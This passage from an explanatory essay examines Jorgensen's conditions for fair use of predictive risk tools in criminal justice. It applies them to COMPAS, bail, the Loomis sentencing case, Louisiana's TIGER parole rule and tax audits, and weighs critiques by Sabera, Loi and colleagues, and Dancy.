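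Defenders of COMPAS reply that a given score indicates much the same chance of rearrest in both groups, and that unequal error rates then follow from unequal rearrest rates. Suppose police rearrest 500 of 1,000 people in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60 per cent of the people who are rearrested, and 60 per cent of the people it flags are rearrested. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40 per cent of the 500 who were not rearrested. In the second it flags 300, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17 per cent of the 700 who were not rearrested. Holsinger and colleagues rely on this reasoning. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) accepts that a tool can be free of predictive bias in this sense and still have unequal effects, depending on how officials use it.

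The burdens condition depends instead on what each of the 404 and each of the 254 gets in return. They may live in a slightly safer city, but so does everyone else, and only they go to jail for it. So the condition fails for the white defendants as well as the Black ones. If a developer equalised the errors at 329 in each group, 658 people would still have the same complaint.

Jorgensen does not really answer the reply that every defendant may have a reason to prefer the tool before anyone calculates a score. They would have one if judges without a tool would have wrongly detained 500 people in each group. Once the scores are in, the people the tool flags can still complain, and some of them would have gone free under the old system. Her reference to the individuals who must bear the burdens suggests that she weighs gains at this later point. But she also says that whether the tools are a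 worthwhile improvement depends on the alternative, and the participants who overestimated violent crime suggest that the alternative can be bad.

How a court uses the score also matters. If a high score led to a reminder before each hearing, or to a place in a treatment programme that the defendant wanted, the people flagged might well be better off.

### Bail

Jorgensen thinks that cash bail violates the right whether or not a court uses an algorithm. The court sets a sum, typically $10,000, and returns it if the defendant appears. Among people who stay in jail because they cannot post a bail bond, the median income is $15,109 a year, and 37 per cent earn less than $9,489. Typical bail is therefore about eight months' income for the median person in this group. Of two defendants with the same charge and the same bail, one may pay and go back to work while the poorer one waits in jail, loses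 their job and gets nothing to make up for it.

Jorgensen objects to a popular reform that waives bail for people with low risk scores. Although the reform uses scores only to help people, those left in jail will be the ones with the markers of disadvantage that raise a score. On the COMPAS figures, releasing everyone with a low score would free 746 of 1,000 white defendants who would not be rearrested, but only 596 of 1,000 such Black defendants. She also worries that once cash bail hurts only marginalised people, the majority can ignore it, so a partial reform may be worse than none.

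This last step is hard to reconcile with the rest of her paper, because telling the 596 that they must stay in jail to keep up the pressure on behalf of others would go against the separateness of persons. She also offers no evidence that partial reforms block fuller ones. She does allow that the reform may still be an improvement, and her objection works better as a reason to pursue further reform afterward.

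Jorgensen's preferred solution is to end cash bail as a general practice, as Illinois did in September 2023. Judges there still have to decide whom to detain before trial, so ending cash bail doesn't settle whether they may use predictions in those decisions.

### Sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, and the trial court convicted him of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge cited his COMPAS results when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision. Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that he had a right to an individualised sentence, and that the tool should not have considered his sex.

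The court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis had seen his own answers and scores, and that outside studies had checked the tool's accuracy. Judges could consider a score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and they had to receive a written warning about the tool's possible shortcomings.

Jorgensen's conditions are stricter than the court's. Loomis could see his answers but not which of them counted or how much, so the transparency condition is not met, and warning the judge does not change that. According to the company's materials, the general recidivism scale uses age, criminal associates and problems with education and work, all of which Jorgensen excludes. The judge had other reasons for the sentence, but Jorgensen's conditions apply to any factor that officials use as a predictor, even one that only decides a close case. The court considered a sentence individualised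 if the judge looks at the whole person, which is close to the personalisation reading that Jorgensen rejects.

The court's argument about sex is stronger. It reasoned that a tool that ignores sex will misclassify both men and women, because men reoffend more often. Pooling them gives women scores that are too high because of what men do. Jorgensen wants the law to respect this kind of complaint, yet her control condition forbids adjusting the score for sex. She could answer that courts should then not use the score at all, which fits her general doubts about these tools.

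### Parole

Burgess left the final decision to the parole board, but Louisiana now makes much of it depend on a score. In April 2025, Richard Webster reported for Verite News and ProPublica that a state law, in force from August 2024, barred prisoners from seeking parole unless a tool called TIGER rated them low risk. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who used a wheelchair, had taken classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. TIGER rated him a moderate risk, and he lost his parole hearing two months before it was due. About 13,000 prisoners had moderate or high ratings, although some of them would have been ineligible for parole anyway.

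TIGER relied on facts from before prison that a prisoner cannot change, and gave no credit for rehabilitation. Even if it is enough that Alexander once had control over those facts, he had no warning at the time that he would later lose a hearing because of them. Jorgensen objects to this kind of retroactivity in machine learning, but here a legislature produced it with an ordinary scoring tool.

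The rule also fits a warning near the end of her paper. She thinks the most natural instruction to officials is that a high score may be enough for an adverse decision but is not required for one, and that this produces "the worst of both worlds". Suppose 100 prisoners would not reoffend if released. The tool wrongly rates 30 of them as too risky. The board on its own would wrongly refuse 40, including 12 of those 30. If a bad score blocks parole and the board can still refuse people with good scores, 58 of the 100 stay in prison. The tool prevents none of the board's mistakes and adds 18 of its own, yet the outcome looks more objective than before. If the state refused parole only when a prisoner had a bad score and the board also opposed release, 12 would stay in prison, though the state would also release more people who go on to reoffend.

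A parole tool can take account of what prisoners do. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) used data from a tool in use for more than 15 years to build readable models in which progress in rehabilitation always lowers the score. These models predicted better than the existing tool and had smaller gaps in error rates between groups. Where several models were about equally accurate but disagreed about a prisoner, the researchers found that using the lowest score worked well. Rewarding progress partly meets the control condition, but a model that does so can still count age, which prisoners cannot control.

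### Street crime and white-collar crime

Jorgensen is most sceptical about using prediction against street crime. Homicides are very hard to predict, and she thinks that crimes such as car theft and burglary do relatively minor harm that money can compensate for. Preventing one of them therefore does little good compared with the harm a false positive does to the person flagged. The predictors also tend to track poverty, and prediction is unlikely to deter crimes that have deep social causes. Her argument works well for car theft but less well for robbery and assault, which she also counts as street crime, because the harm they do is often serious and hard to repair.

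Jorgensen is more hopeful about using algorithms against fraud, wage theft and other white-collar crime. She says these offences are more predictable and each has more victims. She adds that the people who commit them are mostly well off, so extra scrutiny is little more than a hassle for them, and that they are less likely to belong to a group that already suffers injustice. She cites no studies for these claims.

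In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it did not use race to select returns. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes. For them, an audit can be more than an inconvenience, because it can delay a refund they need for rent.

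The study shows that a search for financial wrongdoing can fall heavily on the poor. It does not refute Jorgensen, because most of these audits are civil matters and a mistaken claim for a tax credit is not what most people mean by white-collar crime. Much depends on how the agency sets the algorithm's target. In the researchers' simulations, looking for wrongly claimed credits or trying to avoid audits that found nothing tended to raise audit rates for Black taxpayers, but choosing the credit claimants who had underreported the most tax did not. Jorgensen's proposal therefore needs to be limited to large sums or powerful offenders, because people investigated for "financial crime" are not necessarily well off.

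She also says that the reasons against secret proxies are "far less weighty" for white-collar crime. This is hard to reconcile with the transparency condition, which she says any predictor in criminal law must meet. A rich banker may not belong to a disadvantaged group, but he can still complain that secrecy undermines his autonomy.

One solution is to allow secrecy only when an agency is deciding whose accounts to examine, and to require disclosure before anyone faces a trial or a sentence. That would fit Jorgensen's remark that secret proxies may be acceptable in many administrative decisions. But her white-collar passage mentions false convictions and longer sentences alongside extra scrutiny, so she seems to allow secrecy at later stages too. If she does, transparency is a strong presumption that other considerations can outweigh, and a defender of secret tools against street crime may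 ask why nothing could outweigh it there.

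## How other scholars have received and challenged the test

Most work on fair algorithms is about whether a tool treats one group worse than another. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who had discussed some of Jorgensen's ideas with her before the paper appeared, surveys this work in *Algorithmic Fairness*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She cites Jorgensen for the claim that people are entitled to know which factors may affect their scores, so that they can make informed choices about how to act. She also reports Jorgensen's view that this matters most in criminal law, because legitimate law must be public.

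### Comparing groups and asking what each person is owed

Hellman follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in separating comparative complaints, that one person or group fares worse than another, from non-comparative complaints, that someone fares worse than they ought to, however others fare. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute made comparative arguments, ProPublica about error rates and the company about what a given score meant in each group. Equal error rates would have resolved ProPublica's complaint, but harmless defendants who were still jailed would have had a non-comparative complaint.

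The complaints that Jorgensen's test supports are mostly non-comparative. A defendant who cannot avoid a predictor, or cannot find out what it is, has a grievance under her test even if the tool treats everyone alike. The main exception is her exclusion of marks of disadvantage, since people are disadvantaged only relative to others. Her phrase "fair distribution" can make the test seem more comparative than it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some scholars would keep the word "fairness" for comparative complaints and call the rest matters of justice. American constitutional law draws a similar distinction between equal protection and due process. Eric Loomis challenged his COMPAS score under due process, and a challenge based on Jorgensen's conditions would mostly be a due process claim too.

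Hellman discusses Jorgensen under the complaint that algorithms are inscrutable. That fits the paper's transparency condition, but the paper is at least as much about another complaint on Hellman's list, that officials judge individuals by generalising from groups. Hellman also distinguishes two reasons for wanting an explanation. People who know what affected their score can spot mistakes, and explaining a decision may be part of respecting the person it affects. For the second reason she cites a 2025 article by Grant, Behrends and Basl. (Jeff Behrends had commented on a draft of Jorgensen's paper.) Jorgensen's main reason is that people should be able to avoid the predictors, and an explanation that arrives with the score comes too late for that.

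The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) also questions the usual debate. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, he argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, so one has to study the organisations that use it. Jorgensen's test requires some of the same information, since nobody can weigh burdens against benefits without knowing what officials do with a score.

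### Sabera's case against predictive punishment

Tashmia Sabera of the University of Wisconsin–Madison replies to Jorgensen directly. She agrees that removing bias would leave a deeper problem, but thinks Jorgensen's conditions are too weak to solve it. Sabera (2025), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argues that courts and police should not use actuarial predictions about individuals at all. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

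1. Treating someone as an individual means respecting their autonomy, which is their standing as the author of their own choices.
2. According to the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, this has two parts. Officials must see a person's past decisions as that person's own (the character condition), and must recognise that the person can reflect on their inclinations and control them in future (the agency condition).
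3. The theory of punishment that best fits these conditions is negative retributivism, on which the state may punish only the guilty, and never more than they deserve.
4. A longer sentence based on a prediction punishes a person for something they have not done, and assumes that they will fail to control themselves.
5. So predictions must not add to anyone's punishment, and police should avoid them for the same reason.

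The 2021 paper supports replies to several of her objections, though nobody should take the replies below as Jorgensen's own.

Sabera objects that Jorgensen overlooks autonomy and reduces the right to a narrow kind of fairness. This is hard to reconcile with the text. Jorgensen says that law respects people's autonomy only if it lets them anticipate what it requires, and she derives the control condition from the idea that sanctions must follow responsible agency. She denies only that the right protects autonomy alone. Cash bail gives her some support. Defendants who cannot pay it have a complaint even if the court made no prediction from group membership and did not deny that they make their own choices.

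Sabera's better argument is that the conditions fail to respect autonomy even if the right is about something else. Suppose a court uses only missed hearings to decide whom to detain. The defendant could have attended and knew that absences counted, so this meets the control and transparency conditions. But the court still assumes that he will do it again, which seems to ignore his capacity to do better. Jorgensen doubts that a mere prediction is disrespectful. But she also holds that statistical evidence can never justify harming someone without further support, and she does not explain what provides that support when a predictor passes her test. In other work, she argues that evidence drawn from a person's own voluntary behaviour lowers the moral stakes of a mistake. This suggests an answer, since missed hearings, unlike postcodes, are evidence of that kind.

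Eidelson may also agree with Jorgensen here. Sabera reports that he allows officials to use statistics if they take proper account of what a person has chosen and leave room for that person to choose differently. He also does not expect them to go to unreasonable lengths to find individual evidence. A tool limited to missed hearings could perhaps meet this standard, so Eidelson's two conditions are not enough to support Sabera's complete ban, which depends on her claim about desert.

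### Does desert rule out prediction?

Negative retributivism sets a maximum for punishment. Suppose that a burglar deserves up to four years in prison, and that a judge would normally impose two but imposes three because of his high risk score. The burglar is guilty and three years is within what he deserves, so the sentence does not break the rule. Sabera herself says that negative retributivism leaves room for some forward-looking aims. She needs a further principle to forbid the third year, such as that equally guilty offenders should receive equal sentences. Many retributivists would accept this principle, but it is stronger than the view she defends.

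Sabera says that writers who focus on fairness, including Jorgensen, neglect proportionality. But Jorgensen does say that nobody may face disproportionate punishment after conviction. On her view, then, a score could at most adjust a sentence within the proportionate range, and only if its predictors met all three conditions. Sabera can fairly reply that Jorgensen never says how to tell when a sentence is disproportionate. Without some account of desert, a state could declare wide ranges proportionate and let the scores largely determine sentences within them.

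Desert is less useful before trial, when the court has not yet found anyone guilty. Sabera considers the objection that many legal systems allow preventive detention, which can be as hard on a person as punishment. She replies that detention is acceptable in rare cases where someone's own highly suspicious actions pose a grave danger, and that posing such a danger can count as a form of desert. Limiting detention to these cases is attractive, and much of the conduct she has in mind, such as preparing an armed robbery, is already a crime in many places. But treating danger as a form of desert is risky for her, because a defender of risk tools will say that the tools measure danger. She can block this reply only by insisting that the evidence come from the person's actions, which is close to what Jorgensen's control condition already requires.

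She accepts what her position implies in extreme cases. Even if a convicted person had a high risk of going on to incite genocide, she would not allow the state to imprison them for longer because of that prediction.

### Factors that only look controllable

Sabera's next objection is that people's circumstances shape even the things they seem to control. COMPAS asks how often a person feels discouraged and who their friends are. Someone who grew up in a neighbourhood with a lot of crime and went to a badly funded school is more likely to have friends with arrest records, and someone who meets constant prejudice is more likely to feel discouraged. Sabera asks how far a developer would have to go to cut these ties. (At one point she states the control condition backwards, writing that predictors must lie beyond a person's control. She has it right a paragraph earlier, and her argument uses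 the correct version.)

Neither of Sabera's examples would pass Jorgensen's test. Jorgensen explicitly excludes the number of a person's acquaintances who have arrest records, and hardly anyone can decide how often to feel discouraged. Sabera also says that Jorgensen calls this difficulty the "entrapment" problem and offers the burdens condition as the solution. "Entrapment" appears only in the titles of two works that Jorgensen cites in a footnote, and the burdens condition could not be the solution, because a predictor has to meet all three conditions.

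The general worry still applies after these corrections. Poverty probably has some influence on every predictor a court might want to use. If any influence disqualifies a predictor, none will pass the test, and Jorgensen does not say how much is acceptable.

Sabera faces a version of the same problem. In the footnote just mentioned, Jorgensen observes that children who grow up in concentrated urban poverty have far worse prospects than most of avoiding crime. If circumstances can undermine a person's control over whether he misses a hearing, they can also undermine his control over whether he commits a burglary, which weakens the claim that he fully deserves his sentence. Sabera separately requires that punishment not worsen existing injustice, which may help, but she does not say how much a deprived childhood should reduce a sentence.

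### White-collar crime and proportionality

Jorgensen is more willing to allow prediction against fraud than against street crime. Sabera objects that this violates ordinal proportionality, the principle that more serious crimes should receive harsher punishments. Sabera finds it odd that fraudsters should face more scrutiny and longer sentences than people who commit violent crimes.

The objection does not work against increased scrutiny. Suppose that robbery carries five years and fraud two, and that an algorithm helps investigators catch 30 per cent of frauds instead of 10. More fraudsters go to prison, but each still serves less time than a robber. The objection does work against longer sentences, which Jorgensen lists among the burdens that algorithms might impose in financial cases. If a risk score raised the fraudster's sentence from two years to six, the fraudster would serve more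 time than the robber. Jorgensen could meet the objection by restricting the proposal to investigations, which would weaken her main argument only slightly.

Sabera also calls Jorgensen's empirical claims about the two types of crime somewhat ad hoc, which is fair, since Jorgensen cites no studies for them. Sabera's objection that predictions about white-collar offenders may also use factors they can't control is less persuasive. Jorgensen's control condition applies equally to both types of crime, and she relaxes only her objection to secrecy when she discusses white-collar crime.

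Two of Sabera's remaining points are closer to Jorgensen's position than she suggests. Sabera says Jorgensen treats criminal law like other areas of public law, although criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts ask only which side is more likely to be right. But Jorgensen allows secret predictors in many administrative decisions and rejects them, with few exceptions, in criminal law because the stakes are higher there. Sabera also doubts that predictive punishment prevents much crime, and warns that people labelled high risk may begin to act as the label predicts. If so, the tools bring few benefits to anyone, and they fail the burdens condition.

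The two philosophers' positions are similar in practice, because Jorgensen suspects that few uses of prediction in criminal law can pass her test. Sabera would still let governments use algorithms to find the causes of crime and design long-term policies, such as reducing poverty, as long as these respect individual rights and do not harm vulnerable groups.

### Would the evidence survive in a just society?

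In *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025), Michele Loi, Marcello Di Bello and Nicolò Cangiotti propose a different test. They do not cite Jorgensen, although she thanks Di Bello in her paper for comments and discussion. They begin with two imaginary systems for sending out police patrols. One uses records of past crime to predict where crime will happen. The other uses cameras, spread evenly over the city, to find suspects after someone reports a violent crime. Both send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods and expose innocent residents to more stops, yet the predictive system seems less fair.

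They explain the difference by asking why each type of evidence is informative. Past crime predicts future crime in a neighbourhood partly because segregation and disinvestment concentrated poverty there. Without those injustices, the records would tell the police much less. A camera would record an assault just as well in a just society. The test therefore has four steps:

1. Find the mechanism that makes the evidence informative about the outcome.
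2. Ask whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the injustice.
4. Ask whether the evidence would still be informative there. If so, it passes.

Whether evidence passes the test depends on the mechanism, not the type of data. Records of past theft at a busy railway station pass, because crowds and distraction would attract pickpockets anywhere. When evidence fails, Loi and colleagues call for greater caution in using it to punish or restrict people, a weaker demand than Jorgensen's. They also think failing the test is a reason to use the evidence to support people. If a neighbourhood has more crime because the state neglected it, the city has more reason to pay for street lighting or community mediation there.

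One of their examples bears directly on the control condition, although they aim it at agency-based theories in general. They imagine two tools for predicting reoffending. One uses income and postcode, and the other measures stress hormones and heart rate, which they suppose reliably indicate an impulsive temperament. They expect many people to find the hormone tool less troubling, even though nobody can consciously control their hormone levels. If control were all that mattered, the two tools should seem about equally bad.

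Jorgensen can explain the difference without giving up the idea that control matters. Her test rejects both tools, but there is a further reason to reject the first, because income and postcode are also marks of disadvantage. The example is good evidence that control is not the only thing that matters, which she already accepts, but it does not show that the hormone tool is acceptable. A prisoner kept in prison an extra year because of a blood test could complain that he had not caused the result and could not change it. The authors' own test gives him no grounds for that complaint, though they present it as one filter among others and leave room for further objections.

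The test is also hard to apply to criminal records. Loi and colleagues say that whether past convictions pass depends on why they predict reoffending. Convictions fail if they predict it because people return to the same deprived conditions, but pass at least in part if some people are simply reckless and would reoffend in any society. Each explanation is probably true of some offenders, and courts can't tell how many because they can't observe a just society. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, which seems right for postcodes but optimistic for convictions. They also group the Public Safety Assessment with COMPAS as relying on factors such as address and employment, but the Public Safety Assessment uses neither.

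### Dancy and the value of choice

Tatiana Dancy of Melbourne Law School defends limits much like Jorgensen's with a different argument. In *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (2026), she argues that people have good reasons to want punishment to depend on how they behave when they have real options, and that these reasons support restricting the variables that can affect punitive decisions. She develops the argument in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in Australian Corrective Services* (2025), using the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of the value of choice rather than Jorgensen's conditions.

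There she criticises the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which prison services in New South Wales, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory use for several thousand offenders a year. It records 54 facts about each person, and the score can affect where a prisoner is held and the advice a parole board receives. Having dead or "uncaring" parents, being in a violent relationship or relying on social assistance raises the score. The manual treats stamp collecting and weekend barbecues as rewarding ways to spend time.

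Dancy gives two main reasons for wanting punishment to respond to choice. First, a person who can affect the outcome has a chance to avoid prison. Second, if the state punishes some people more because of facts they cannot influence, it symbolically marks them as less able to follow the rules. She claims that a system of punishment is justified only if people had a worthwhile opportunity to avoid punishment, which requires clear rules published in advance and decent conditions in which to follow them. Unlike Sabera, she does not rely on desert.

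Dancy's account helps with the question of how hard a predictor can acceptably be to avoid. The Australian tool raises the score of someone who has not recently taken part in a club, union or church. A prisoner who knew this could join a church after release, so the factor is within his control. Dancy objects that people don't have reason to want this sort of choice. People also shouldn't have to abandon friends or family to stay out of prison. Jorgensen reaches similar results by borrowing Underwood's protection for private behaviour and by listing acquaintances among the excluded factors. Dancy offers a single explanation for both, but deciding which sacrifices are unreasonable still takes judgement.

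The table applies the three approaches to some of the predictors discussed so far. The verdicts are interpretations, and the last column follows Dancy's argument.

| Predictor | Can people control it? | Would it still predict in a just society? | Do people have a choice worth wanting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living in a poor neighbourhood | Rarely | Probably not | No |
| Being young | No | Probably | No |
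| Stress hormones, as imagined above | No | Yes | No |
| Not belonging to a club or church | Mostly, but it is private | Unclear | No |
| Missing a court hearing | Mostly | Partly | Yes, if they could get there |
| Making threats during the offence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The disagreement about age matters most in practice, because tools such as the Public Safety Assessment use age. Young people would probably commit more crime than older people even in a just society, so Loi and colleagues' test gives little reason to remove age from a tool. Jorgensen and Dancy both have reason to remove it.

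Dancy also doubts that the right to be treated as an individual is needed. She sees nothing wrong with statistics as such. A doctor who chooses a treatment because it worked for similar patients still treats the patient as an individual, and in her view a prediction is individual enough if it uses facts about the person that serve a justified aim. She instead bases her limits on predictors on the value of choice. Jorgensen could accept much of this, since she holds that the right protects no special interest of its own. But the value of choice supports only the control and transparency parts of Jorgensen's test. It doesn't settle what the state owes to people whom even a good predictor wrongly flags. Jorgensen still needs the separateness of persons to justify the requirement that those same people benefit.

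### Jorgensen's later work

Jorgensen (2025) returned to prediction in *Protect, Serve, Predict?*, which *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* published online in September 2025. Her CV from that year also lists a forthcoming commentary, *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, on the Tanner Lectures that the philosopher Seth Lazar gave at Stanford on AI and human values. The commentary is due to appear in *Connected by Code*, a book from Oxford University Press.
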